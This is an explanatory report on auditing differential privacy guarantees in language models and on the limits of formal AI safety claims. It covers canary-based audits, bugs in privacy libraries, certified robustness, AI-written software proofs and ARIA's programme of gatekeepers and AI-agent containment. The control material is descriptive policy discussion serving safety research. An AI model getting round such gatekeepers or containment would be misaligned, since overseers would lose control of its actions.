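In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) report the first audit to measure any leakage from a privately trained language model under realistic conditions. The auditor could plant text in the training data but could then see only the final model's word probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with a claimed ε of 4. They created 1,000 test strings, called canaries, and included half of them in the training data. Their best canaries consisted of random tokens followed by a special token new to the model.

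Across four combinations of dataset and training method, these canaries gave an average ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence. Canaries with ordinary random endings, which developers had used in their own reports, gave 0.09. An auditor using only the random canaries would have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing.

The result also depended heavily on how the model was trained, even though the claimed ε was always 4:

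| Training set-up | Measured ε (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Main set-up: model sees each canary about 100 times | 0.84 |
| About 10 times, in fewer updates | 0.91 |
| About once | 0 |
| About 10 times, with each batch a tenth of the usual size | 0.43 |
| Model learns to predict the whole text, as in pretraining | 0 |

This audit could not have refuted the claim, because the auditor made 100 guesses, and getting all of them right would have demonstrated an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence. The experiment shows how much leakage an outsider can detect, which is about a quarter of what the proof permits. The same method would work poorly on VaultGemma, which was trained to predict whole texts, made only about four passes over its data, and used a tiny fraction of it in each batch.

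Mitchell and colleagues, all at Google, audited a much larger model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which they fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. They used the original model to write 6,000 canary emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. These emails were odd enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary text for the model to learn. Half of them went into the training data. Mitchell and colleagues scored each of the 6,000 by how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of its text, then used the bell-curve method to turn the scores into a μ.

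These canaries contain nobody's real information, so an auditor can read them and insert multiple copies without putting anyone at risk. The copies test what happens to a secret that occurs in many records. But inserting each canary ten times replaced 6.4% of the training data, probably more than a developer would accept in a commercial model.

Most of these experiments used ordinary training, without differential privacy. In tests with it, the new canaries still revealed leakage in cases where every other kind gave a μ below 1.35. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to guessing correctly 75% of the time.

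The team also tested a common way of sharing sensitive data, in which an organisation keeps its model private and releases only artificial records generated by the model. They trained a second model on 100,000 artificial emails. The emails leaked less than the first model did, but the second model could still complete some canaries that appeared only in the first model's training data.

### Testing a model after its release

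All these audits require someone to plant canaries before training, so an outsider needs the developer's cooperation or enough money to repeat the training. With a finished model, the auditor can instead compare its performance on texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be, but the two groups may differ in other ways. If the second group consists of newer articles, the model may do worse on them because it doesn't know about recent events. Such a difference could explain why some attacks on fine-tuned models scored higher than the models' claimed ε allows.

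Rossi et al. (2025) offer a partial solution in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*. Web text contains many random strings, such as cryptographic keys, file hashes and shortened links. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format, so the real and new ones differ only in whether the model saw them. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead uses statistics to correct for other differences between the training data and the comparison data. It likens planted canaries to a randomised trial and after-the-fact audits to an observational study. The analogy is fair, because the audit's results depend on how well the correction works. Both methods require the auditor to know some of what was in the training data.

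### Errors in privacy software

Cebere and colleagues tested programs more directly, by examining what happens inside them. Their tool runs a program on a small dataset and records every call to a function that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each of those functions return the same result as before. With those results fixed, everything else in the program should stay the same, and any other difference means that private data has leaked without passing through the noise functions. The tool also measures how much the input to each noise function changed and compares this with the program's declared sensitivity.

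| Software | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Set the noise from only the lower end of each variable's range | Too little noise, or none if the range starts at zero |
| SmartNoise, covariance | Limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then used the original | One extreme record can outweigh the noise |
| MOSTLY AI, synthetic data | Ran two noisy calculations but counted one | Up to twice the stated ε for that step |
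| Synthcity, PrivBayes | Noise formula can equal zero | Exact values released |
| Opacus, DP-SGD | Treated the exact number of records as public | Leaks the dataset's size, which matters mainly for small datasets |

Most of these errors were in the code around the noise, like the reversed budget shares in the census test file. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it was still there. The team found no violations in several other packages, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. It stopped at the first error in each program, so the 13 violations are not a full count.

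This method needs the source code but very little computing power, and developers can run it every time they change a program. It currently works only on programs that run on a single machine, where the tester can control the random numbers. It can't yet test large models, whose guarantees matter to the most people, because developers train them on many machines.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022), the best-known audit of private training code, examined a variant of DP-SGD called Backpropagation Clipping. The method's claimed result was 98.9% accuracy in recognising handwritten digits at an ε of 0.21 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, a privacy guarantee about 30 times better than any earlier method's. The auditors mislabelled one image of a digit and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without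 it.

Their rule answered "present" for 4,922 of the models with the image and 174 of those without. After very cautious confidence limits, the rates were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%, so

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

This is 13 times the claimed value, and the chance of getting such a large gap by luck was below 1 in 10 billion. The test used far more models than it needed. About 1,000 would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

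The error arose because the program divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it, then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small, which raises ρ by a factor of nearly 17 million and leaves the proof guaranteeing practically nothing. The attack still measured only 2.79, so an audit can detect an error without showing how large it is. The developers accepted the finding and began to fix the code, and the auditors knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

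In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) studied six public versions of PATE-GAN, a popular method for generating artificial records. Members of the team that invented the method wrote three of them. PATE-GAN splits the private data into separate parts, trains a "teacher" model on each, and lets the rest of the system learn only from the teachers' noisy votes. Each person's record can affect only one teacher, so it can change only one vote.

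The auditors repeatedly trained each of six versions of PATE-GAN with and without a target record, then tried to tell which models had been trained on it. All six leaked more than their stated privacy guarantees allowed. The auditors then read the code and found 19 privacy violations and 5 other bugs. Two versions, including the original, trained a single model on all the data instead of training separate "teacher" models on parts of it, and did not track the privacy loss. SmartNoise's version came closest to the published method but still had an error in its privacy accounting. Other researchers had cited PATE-GAN more than 800 times, and two of the faulty versions belonged to libraries with over 4,500 downloads a month each.

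### Code that shuffles while the proof samples

A guarantee can also fail when the proof and the program are each correct but the program runs a different procedure from the one the proof covers. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that each batch is sampled at random. Most training software instead shuffles the whole dataset and splits it into batches of equal size, which is faster because the computer can read the data in order and the hardware can process every batch the same way.

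Shuffling uses every example exactly once in each pass through the data, which removes some of the uncertainty that hides an example under random sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) explain that developers commonly used shuffling because it was easier to run, but published the ε for random sampling because it was easier to analyse. Working with a simplified version of DP-SGD, they proved that the true ε can be substantially higher than the published one. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) adds that the gap can be large when the noise multiplier is small, and reports no known earlier use of true random sampling with DP-SGD on a massive dataset.

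Annamalai and colleagues measured the gap in actual training. They trained small image classifiers with shuffling and calculated ε as if the program had sampled at random.

| Procedure | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, batches of 100 | 1.0 | At least 3.46 |
| Shuffling, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | At least 0.96 |
| Shuffling only part of the data at a time | 0.1 | At least 0.29 |
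| Forming the batches first, then shuffling their order | 0.1 | At least 1.00 |

The second row does not contradict the claim. The researchers acknowledge that the violations often appeared only with small batches and a powerful attacker who could insert artificial gradients into the training. A customer who can only query the finished model would probably learn much less. But a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold against powerful attackers too, and developers chose their noise levels on that basis. Developers also copy training code from one another, and the two variants in the last rows appeared in 2.6% of the public repositories for non-private training that the team checked. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still shuffle their training data.

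### What a passed audit leaves open

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three procedures that a one-run audit would almost certainly pass, even though none of them provides differential privacy at any finite ε when δ is zero.

| Procedure | Who it exposes | Why the audit misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish one record picked at random | The person picked | The output reveals nothing about the other canaries |
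| Usually publish nothing, but occasionally publish everything | Everyone, on rare occasions | The single run probably published nothing |
| Publish only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even | Anyone whose answer is the only one an attacker doesn't know | The auditor chose all the canaries by coin toss and must guess them all at once |

If the second procedure publishes everything 1% of the time, the auditor's expected success rate is 50.5%. Repeated training would eventually expose all three, but rare failures might take an enormous number of runs to find. The problem in the last row matters most for AI models, because every DP-SGD update sums many gradients, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one canary.

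A passed audit also applies only to the canaries and the attack that the auditor chose. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images before choosing theirs, and they point out that if the attack had failed with that image, this would not have confirmed the guarantee, which has to hold for every possible record. Mitchell and colleagues call a low measurement a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for privacy and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD. A result for one unit of privacy, such as a sequence of text, also doesn't carry over to another, such as a person.

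## Do formal safety claims about AI systems have the same weak points?

Formal safety claims about AI systems have all the weak points of the census guarantee. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the running system can differ from the one in the proof, and getting the guarantee means giving something up. The proven property may also leave out the harm people care about. This problem is much worse for AI safety than for privacy, because researchers can state exactly what differential privacy limits, while there is no agreed definition of a safe AI system.

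| Kind of claim | What the proof establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | No change to an input below a set size alters a classifier's answer | The answer was wrong to begin with |
| Machine-checked proof about software | A program has a stated property for every allowed input, on a modelled computer | The property was too weak |
| Guaranteed safe AI (a proposal) | An AI system keeps the risk of harm below a set level, according to a mathematical model of the world | The model left something out |

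### Certified robustness

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can often change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can test a classifier against known attacks, but a new attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration below a certain size will change the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

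A method called randomised smoothing provides such proofs even for large networks. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with a probability p above one half, g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

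R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this bound and showed that it is tight, so nobody could certify a larger radius from p alone.

The reasoning is the same as in a privacy audit. Changing the input by a distance d shifts the distribution of noisy copies by d. The classifier f can tell the original distribution from the shifted one no better than an auditor can tell a standard bell curve from one shifted by d/σ. The probability of the top answer therefore cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Lecuyer and colleagues with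 popularising the technique, and they derived their guarantee from differential privacy.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and f answers "cat" for 85,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photo. Allowing for sampling error, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 84.6%. Φ⁻¹(0.846) is 1.02, so R is 0.51. If an attacker alters the photo by a distance of 0.3, f must still answer "cat" at least 66% of the time on noisy copies of the altered photo.

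A distance of 0.51 is very small. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a change of that size spread evenly over them would alter each by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1.73, which is well outside the guarantee, and so is putting a sticker on a road sign. On the ImageNet photos, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes smaller than 0.5, which means the classifier was right, and provably stayed right under any such change, on about half of the photos.

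Researchers choose the radius, often as a convenient number for comparing methods, and no regulator or user has tied it to what real attackers do. The choice of distance measure matters as much as the size of the radius, just as the unit of privacy matters as much as ε. Symmetric Gaussian noise can only certify a ball around the input, in which every direction counts equally, though later researchers extended the method to other shapes. A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable, so a wrong answer, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign, can also be certified.

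The drawbacks are also familiar. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the example, certifying one photo took 100,000 runs of the network instead of one. Even if all 100,000 copies had produced the same answer, R could not have exceeded 1.9, because the sample could have missed rare failures. A hundred times as many copies would raise that limit only to 2.4. Privacy auditors face the same difficulty when they try to refute a large ε.

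The guarantee applies only to g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys the faster f has no guarantee. A developer makes the same mistake by shuffling the training data but publishing the ε for random sampling.

Rounding causes a subtler mismatch. Some methods treat the network as a set of equations, without random sampling, and prove that no input in a region changes the answer. Such a proof may assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips and software libraries add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores. If two answers are nearly tied, this difference can change the result. Jia and Rinard, and later Szász and co-authors in 2025, found that rounding errors can invalidate neural network certificates.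 Developers can guard against this by proving the property with a margin, or by modelling the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The author writes the proof in a language that a program called a proof assistant can check step by step. People then have to trust only the kernel, the small part of the assistant that does the checking, and not the proof's author. An untrusted AI model can therefore write the proof.

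Formally verifying software used to take so much expert work that few projects attempted it. The best-known verified operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed how much AI had reduced this effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

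The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source software. Each test calls the library through a particular entry point, and the project covered 239 entry points. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof that the property holds for every input under 64 megabytes, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proof. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test.

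| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| A self-contained program that does one thing at a time | Multithreading and dynamic linking |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Hardware faults and other types of processor |

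The last row matters because most laptops, phones and servers use x86 or Arm chips. The compiled programs they run differ from the ones in the proofs, even when the source code is the same. Claude also patched bugs in some programs, and the proofs for those apply to the patched versions, not to older copies that people still use.

The specification is useful but modest. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. But basing the properties on existing tests left Claude little room to make its job easier by choosing weak properties. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow, a serious kind of memory error, in the widely used library libexpat.

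The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but that doesn't matter much because the proof kernel checks every step. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, and Keles (2026) mentions a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. People still have to check the specification and the models of the processor and of Linux, because a valid proof based on a wrong model can be useless.

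One way to check a formal model is to test it. In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. The proof could not have shown this agreement, because it covered only whether the new interpreter follows the description.

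### Bugs outside the proof

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a clear test of where verified software fails. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct with the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

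The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that they would not bias the search, then had a Claude agent look for bugs. In about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified, believed whatever file size an archive stated. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
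- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, added 24 to a requested size without checking whether the result would fit. For the largest possible request, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and could write far more data into them.

The second bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, so it undermined an assumption behind other verified programs too. Fonseca and co-authors had similarly found bugs outside the proved parts of verified software in 2017. The census's reversed budget shares were also outside the proof.

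These results are good evidence for verification. The proved code survived a long attack, and the failures occurred where no proof applied. In an earlier project by DARPA, the US military research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood expert attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a user told only that lean-zip is "verified" can't know that the archive reader isn't.

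The main theorem is also weaker than it may sound. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, since "decompressing" the unchanged file would return the original. Lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format, so this is not a flaw in the program, but it shows how much a guarantee depends on the exact statement of the theorem.

Keles argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof assumes. Experts once assumed that a verified system had a meaningful specification because their colleagues had spent years building and reviewing it. AI can now produce claims of verification far faster than anyone can review them. Keles sees promise in proofs about compiled code, as in the Anthropic project, because people no longer have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the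 models of the processor and of Linux.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs concern ordinary programs, even when AI writes them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the much more ambitious goal of quantitative guarantees about what an AI system does to the world around it. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

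A hypothetical water tank shows how the parts fit together. The tank overflows at 10 metres, and an AI system controls the pump that fills it. In the world model, the level rises by less than 1 metre between readings when the pump is on, and not at all when it is off. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. The tank starts below 8 metres, and a simple device switches the pump off whenever a reading is 8 or higher. If a reading is below 8, the next one must be below 9, and the level can't rise after a reading of 8 or higher. The level therefore stays below 9 metres, whatever the AI system tells the pump to do.

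The proof is correct, but it depends on the world model. If heavy rain also fills the tank, the tank can overflow without any error in the proof or the software.

Few real dangers can be ruled out completely, so most specifications would have to limit a probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is

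P_M(harm | the system acts) ≤ P_M(harm | it does nothing) + τ, for every M in a chosen set of world models

The set of models allows for cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. As with ε, no theorem can determine the threshold τ, so someone has to choose it. Someone also has to choose the set of models and define "harm".

### What became of the programme

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's actions against such guarantees.

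The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says ARIA cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI for the work because general models had improved so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA's programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but that this hope had proved wrong. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

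The programme, which is due to end in 2027, now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It let the first-round projects on physical systems finish, including one on the supply of medicines, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to areas such as energy and transport.

ARIA made this change because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so it does not show that the original idea was mathematically unsound. But most of the new work resembles the Anthropic project, in which people use AI to prove things about software. A proof that a firewall has no memory errors is valuable and may help contain an AI agent, but it does not establish that the agent's actions are safe.

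Ammann openly discusses the weak points that caused trouble for the census. As AI takes over writing proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions behind them. Those affected need a say in what level of risk is acceptable, and the programme has sought research on how groups could deliberate or bargain over it. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

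### Can anyone specify safety in the open world?

Sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for the dangers people worry about most. They point out that engineers used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Those methods could rule out certain design errors in the computer, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

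The guaranteed safe AI proposal includes the example of a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. To predict whether a new virus would hurt people, the world model would need to cover how the virus behaves in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

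Even a perfect model of physics and biology would need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's cells. Some harms are also hard to define at all. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date, so a specification against misinformation would have to cover what readers already believe and how they will use what they see.

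Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems whose important properties are easy to prove, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary system. They add that engineers already work with simplified models of fluids, materials and circuits, and use safety margins to allow for the models' errors. They also expected AI to greatly reduce the work of producing proofs.

They were right that AI would help with proofs, as the 123 libraries show, but the sceptics had mostly accepted this. Their main doubts were about the models and specifications, and making proofs easier to produce does not resolve those doubts.

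The reply about design is stronger, because a system can often be restricted to actions that are easy to judge. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a pathogen on an official list. Programmers could prove, without simulating any cells, that the software enforces this rule.

But the proof would then be about strings of letters, not harm. The list might omit a dangerous virus, or someone might design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on it. Reducing the 50 letters to 20 would catch more dangerous orders but also block more legitimate research. Someone would have to choose the number, and the proof would be equally valid for either.

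On present evidence, the sceptics are right to doubt broad promises, such as an AI system that provably never misleads anyone. Narrower proofs can still remove some dangers completely, as the defenders argue. Hatfield-Dodds similarly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### Where the comparison with privacy fails

Differential privacy exactly defines the harm it limits. People can dispute the unit of privacy and the size of ε, but once they settle those, they know what the guarantee means. General AI safety has no such definition. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines may look safe to its developer but dangerous to a patient who needs to know the correct dose.

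The privacy guarantee also needs no model of the world, because it concerns only the procedure that produces the output. The kind of safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose depends on predicting what happens after the system acts, so it does not protect against anything the prediction misses.

Composition is also harder, because safety guarantees do not add up the way privacy losses do. Two trading programs might each be provably safe in a market without the other, yet together cause a crash by reacting to each other's sales. Ammann's programme is looking for mathematical rules that would let engineers combine verified parts, but those rules need a model of how the parts interact.

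Safety has no general equivalent of immunity to post-processing either. A scammer can use an AI system's harmless and accurate answer about how banks contact customers to cause harm. A proof about the answer can't rule this out unless it also covers the people who read the answer.

These differences matter less where people already agree on what counts as failure, such as a memory error in any program or a tank overflowing. For broader claims, someone has to define harm before anyone can prove anything about it. The Census Bureau's committee had a statute, a single kind of loss and a number to set, and people still contested its choice. A committee asked to approve a specification for a general-purpose AI system would first have to decide which harms to include.

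## What must be disclosed for a guarantee to be checked, and who can check it?

To check a model's privacy guarantee, outsiders need to know what the guarantee covers, what it leaves out, how strong it is and which program produced the model. They also need some reason to believe that the developer ran that program. Developers could easily publish the details of the guarantee and the program, though few publish all of them. Providing evidence of what ran is much harder. A developer can use cryptography to prove that it followed a stated private training procedure, but the main demonstration used a model with about 41,000 parameters, whereas VaultGemma has 1 billion.

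### What a checkable claim states

A seller of privacy software may promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a protected database. NIST, the US standards agency, used this example when it announced *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging such promises. The guide arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each part depends on the ones below it. For example, a small ε gives little protection if any employee can copy the raw data. NIST therefore advises readers to examine every part before they accept a claim, though following the guide is voluntary.

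Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, had already proposed an "Epsilon Registry" where organisations would have to publish these details. They interviewed people who had deployed differential privacy and found no agreed way to choose ε. Some ran simulations until the results were useful enough for the business, and others started from an earlier system's setting. One team called its budget of 0.1 "an arbitrary choice". Only one approach started from what an attacker might learn, while nearly all the others put usefulness first, as the census committee did.

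The following list combines their proposal with the faults that have turned up in the census and in AI models.

| What to state | Why ε alone is not enough |
|---|---|
| Unit of privacy, with an exact definition of neighbouring datasets | A limit per sequence barely protects someone whose details fill 100 sequences |
| ε and δ, or ρ, with any conversion formula | The same census noise gave an ε of 19.61, 18.19 or 17.43 |
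| Accounting method, and how the program picks batches | Shuffling can leak more than the ε for random sampling allows |
| Everything exempt from the guarantee | Invariants, tokenizers and public pretraining data fall outside the proof |
| Training stages covered, including trial runs | Private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data |
| Other releases based on the same records | Privacy losses add up |
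| Code version and configuration file | A configuration error reversed the census budget shares |
| Audit results, with the canaries, access and number of trials | A weak attack can find nothing in a leaky model |

Trial runs affect the privacy guarantee even if the developer discards the results. Dwork and colleagues imagine a researcher who publishes one statistic if the Speaker of the House is in the data and a different one otherwise. Each statistic could be differentially private on its own, but the choice between them reveals whether the Speaker is in the data. A developer who tries 50 training settings on private data and keeps the best one has also made a choice that depends on the data.

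For repeated releases, Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to publish a "burn rate" (the privacy loss per person over time) and the point at which they would stop using the data. If a developer retrained a model on the same records every three months, with an ε of 2 each time, the total would be 8 after a year by simple addition, but someone who read only the latest announcement would see an ε of 2.

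### The registry that exists

For years the nearest thing to a registry was Damien Desfontaines's web page *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main list includes only projects that have published their privacy parameters and unit of privacy. Projects that merely mention differential privacy go in a separate list at the end.

A fuller registry opened in November 2025, according to *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* from OpenDP, a Harvard-led project that develops open-source privacy tools. The research prototype had 21 entries. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* lists Microsoft, South Korea's statistics office and Apple among the organisations that have reported their own systems. Apple had not published its settings when it adopted differential privacy in 2016.

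Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, set out what an entry should contain, drawing on a study of practitioners by Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. They sort the information into three tiers:

- Tier 1 has the basics, such as who published the product and what it is for.
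- Tier 2 adds the type of differential privacy, the unit of privacy and the parameters.
- Tier 3 adds the accounting, the tuning, links to code and any quantities published without protection.

An entry can therefore reach Tier 2 without mentioning invariants, although nobody can properly compare two budgets without knowing the invariants. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* states that a tier reflects the amount of detail, not the quality of the system. The proposed format includes some easily forgotten items, such as protection against timing and floating-point attacks, but it has no separate fields for audit results, the exact code version or the training stages covered. These missing fields matter more for AI models than for a table of counts.

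The registry's checks are also limited. Every entry relies on what someone has stated, usually in a published document or a signed statement from the organisation. Editors can label an entry "Verified" after two of them have confirmed it against those materials or in an interview, but Altman and colleagues do not expect anyone to review code. Backpropagation Clipping could have earned the label with noise that was 4,096 times too small, because its developers believed that its ε was 0.21.

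It is unclear who will run the registry in the long term. NIST proposed hosting it, and a February 2026 presentation, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, gave a planned launch date of around August. Harvard SEAS says NIST's final decision is pending. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, which has since banned added noise from its own statistics. The ban does not stop NIST from describing other organisations' systems, but it makes the Department an odd host for a registry of differential privacy deployments.

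Dwork and colleagues doubted that companies would disclose their settings voluntarily. A company may think secrecy makes attacks harder, or that customers would not understand the details. A precise public statement also creates legal risk if the software does something different. They therefore wanted a law requiring disclosure. The registry is voluntary, so a company with an embarrassing ε can stay out of it.

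### One published claim against the list

VaultGemma is a good test because Google published much more about it than developers usually do.

| Item | What Google published | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of privacy | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | How many sequences contain a given person's details |
| Strength | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Nothing |
| Accounting | Noise multiplier, batch size and number of updates | Evidence that the run used them |
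| Exemptions | The tokenizer | The text that Google built it from |
| Stages covered | Pretraining from scratch | A total that includes any trial runs on the same text |
| Other releases | That Gemma 2 used the same data | Any limit on what the two models reveal together |
| Code | The main settings and the finished model | A way to confirm which program and configuration produced it |
| Audit | A test for memorised passages, which found none | A lower bound on ε from planted canaries |

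The sixth row is the most awkward because Google had already released Gemma 2, which it trained on the same data without differential privacy. There is no bound on what Gemma 2 reveals about a sequence, so there is none on what the two models reveal together. VaultGemma's ε bounds only what VaultGemma adds. That result still matters, because the project set out to show that private pretraining works at this scale. But VaultGemma's guarantee does little for someone whose phone number is in the data if Gemma 2 has memorised it.

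Most of the other gaps arise because the training data are secret. An outsider with the published settings can recalculate ε, but cannot count how often a person appears in the training data or repeat the training run.

News reports can omit the remaining qualifications. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* said that, in theory, nobody could reconstruct confidential documents from the model even if it had trained on them. The guarantee gives no such assurance for a document that appears many times in the training data.

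Specialists overstate guarantees too. In a 2024 paper on differential privacy in the US government, Khanna, McCormick and colleagues, all at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, wrote that the guarantee "is not conditional and cannot be attacked". But the guarantee depends on the unit it protects, the exemptions and the software, and attackers have broken several implementations.

### Checking what actually ran

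Once a developer has stated the claim, outsiders can check the training run in four main ways.

| Method | What it establishes | Largest demonstration | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | What the published program does | The 2020 census system | Expert time; the developer may have run something else |
| Auditors with private access | What the auditors concluded | Leading AI companies' models | The public has to trust the auditors |
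| Trusted hardware | Which program a chip ran | Gboard models of up to 10 million parameters | Users have to trust the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | That private training followed the stated steps | A model of about 41,000 parameters | About 100 hours |

Code is the easiest thing to disclose, and publishing it lets anyone look for mistakes. To check that the code produced a particular model, an auditor could repeat the training and compare the results. This requires the data, as much computing power as the original run, and control over the small rounding differences between chips, none of which an outsider has for a large commercial model.

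### What auditors see and readers don't

Companies can instead show confidential evidence to a chosen auditor. Two 2026 reviews by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much such evidence can change a judgement. In both, METR gave its opinion of broad claims that Anthropic had based on tests, monitoring and argument rather than formal proof.

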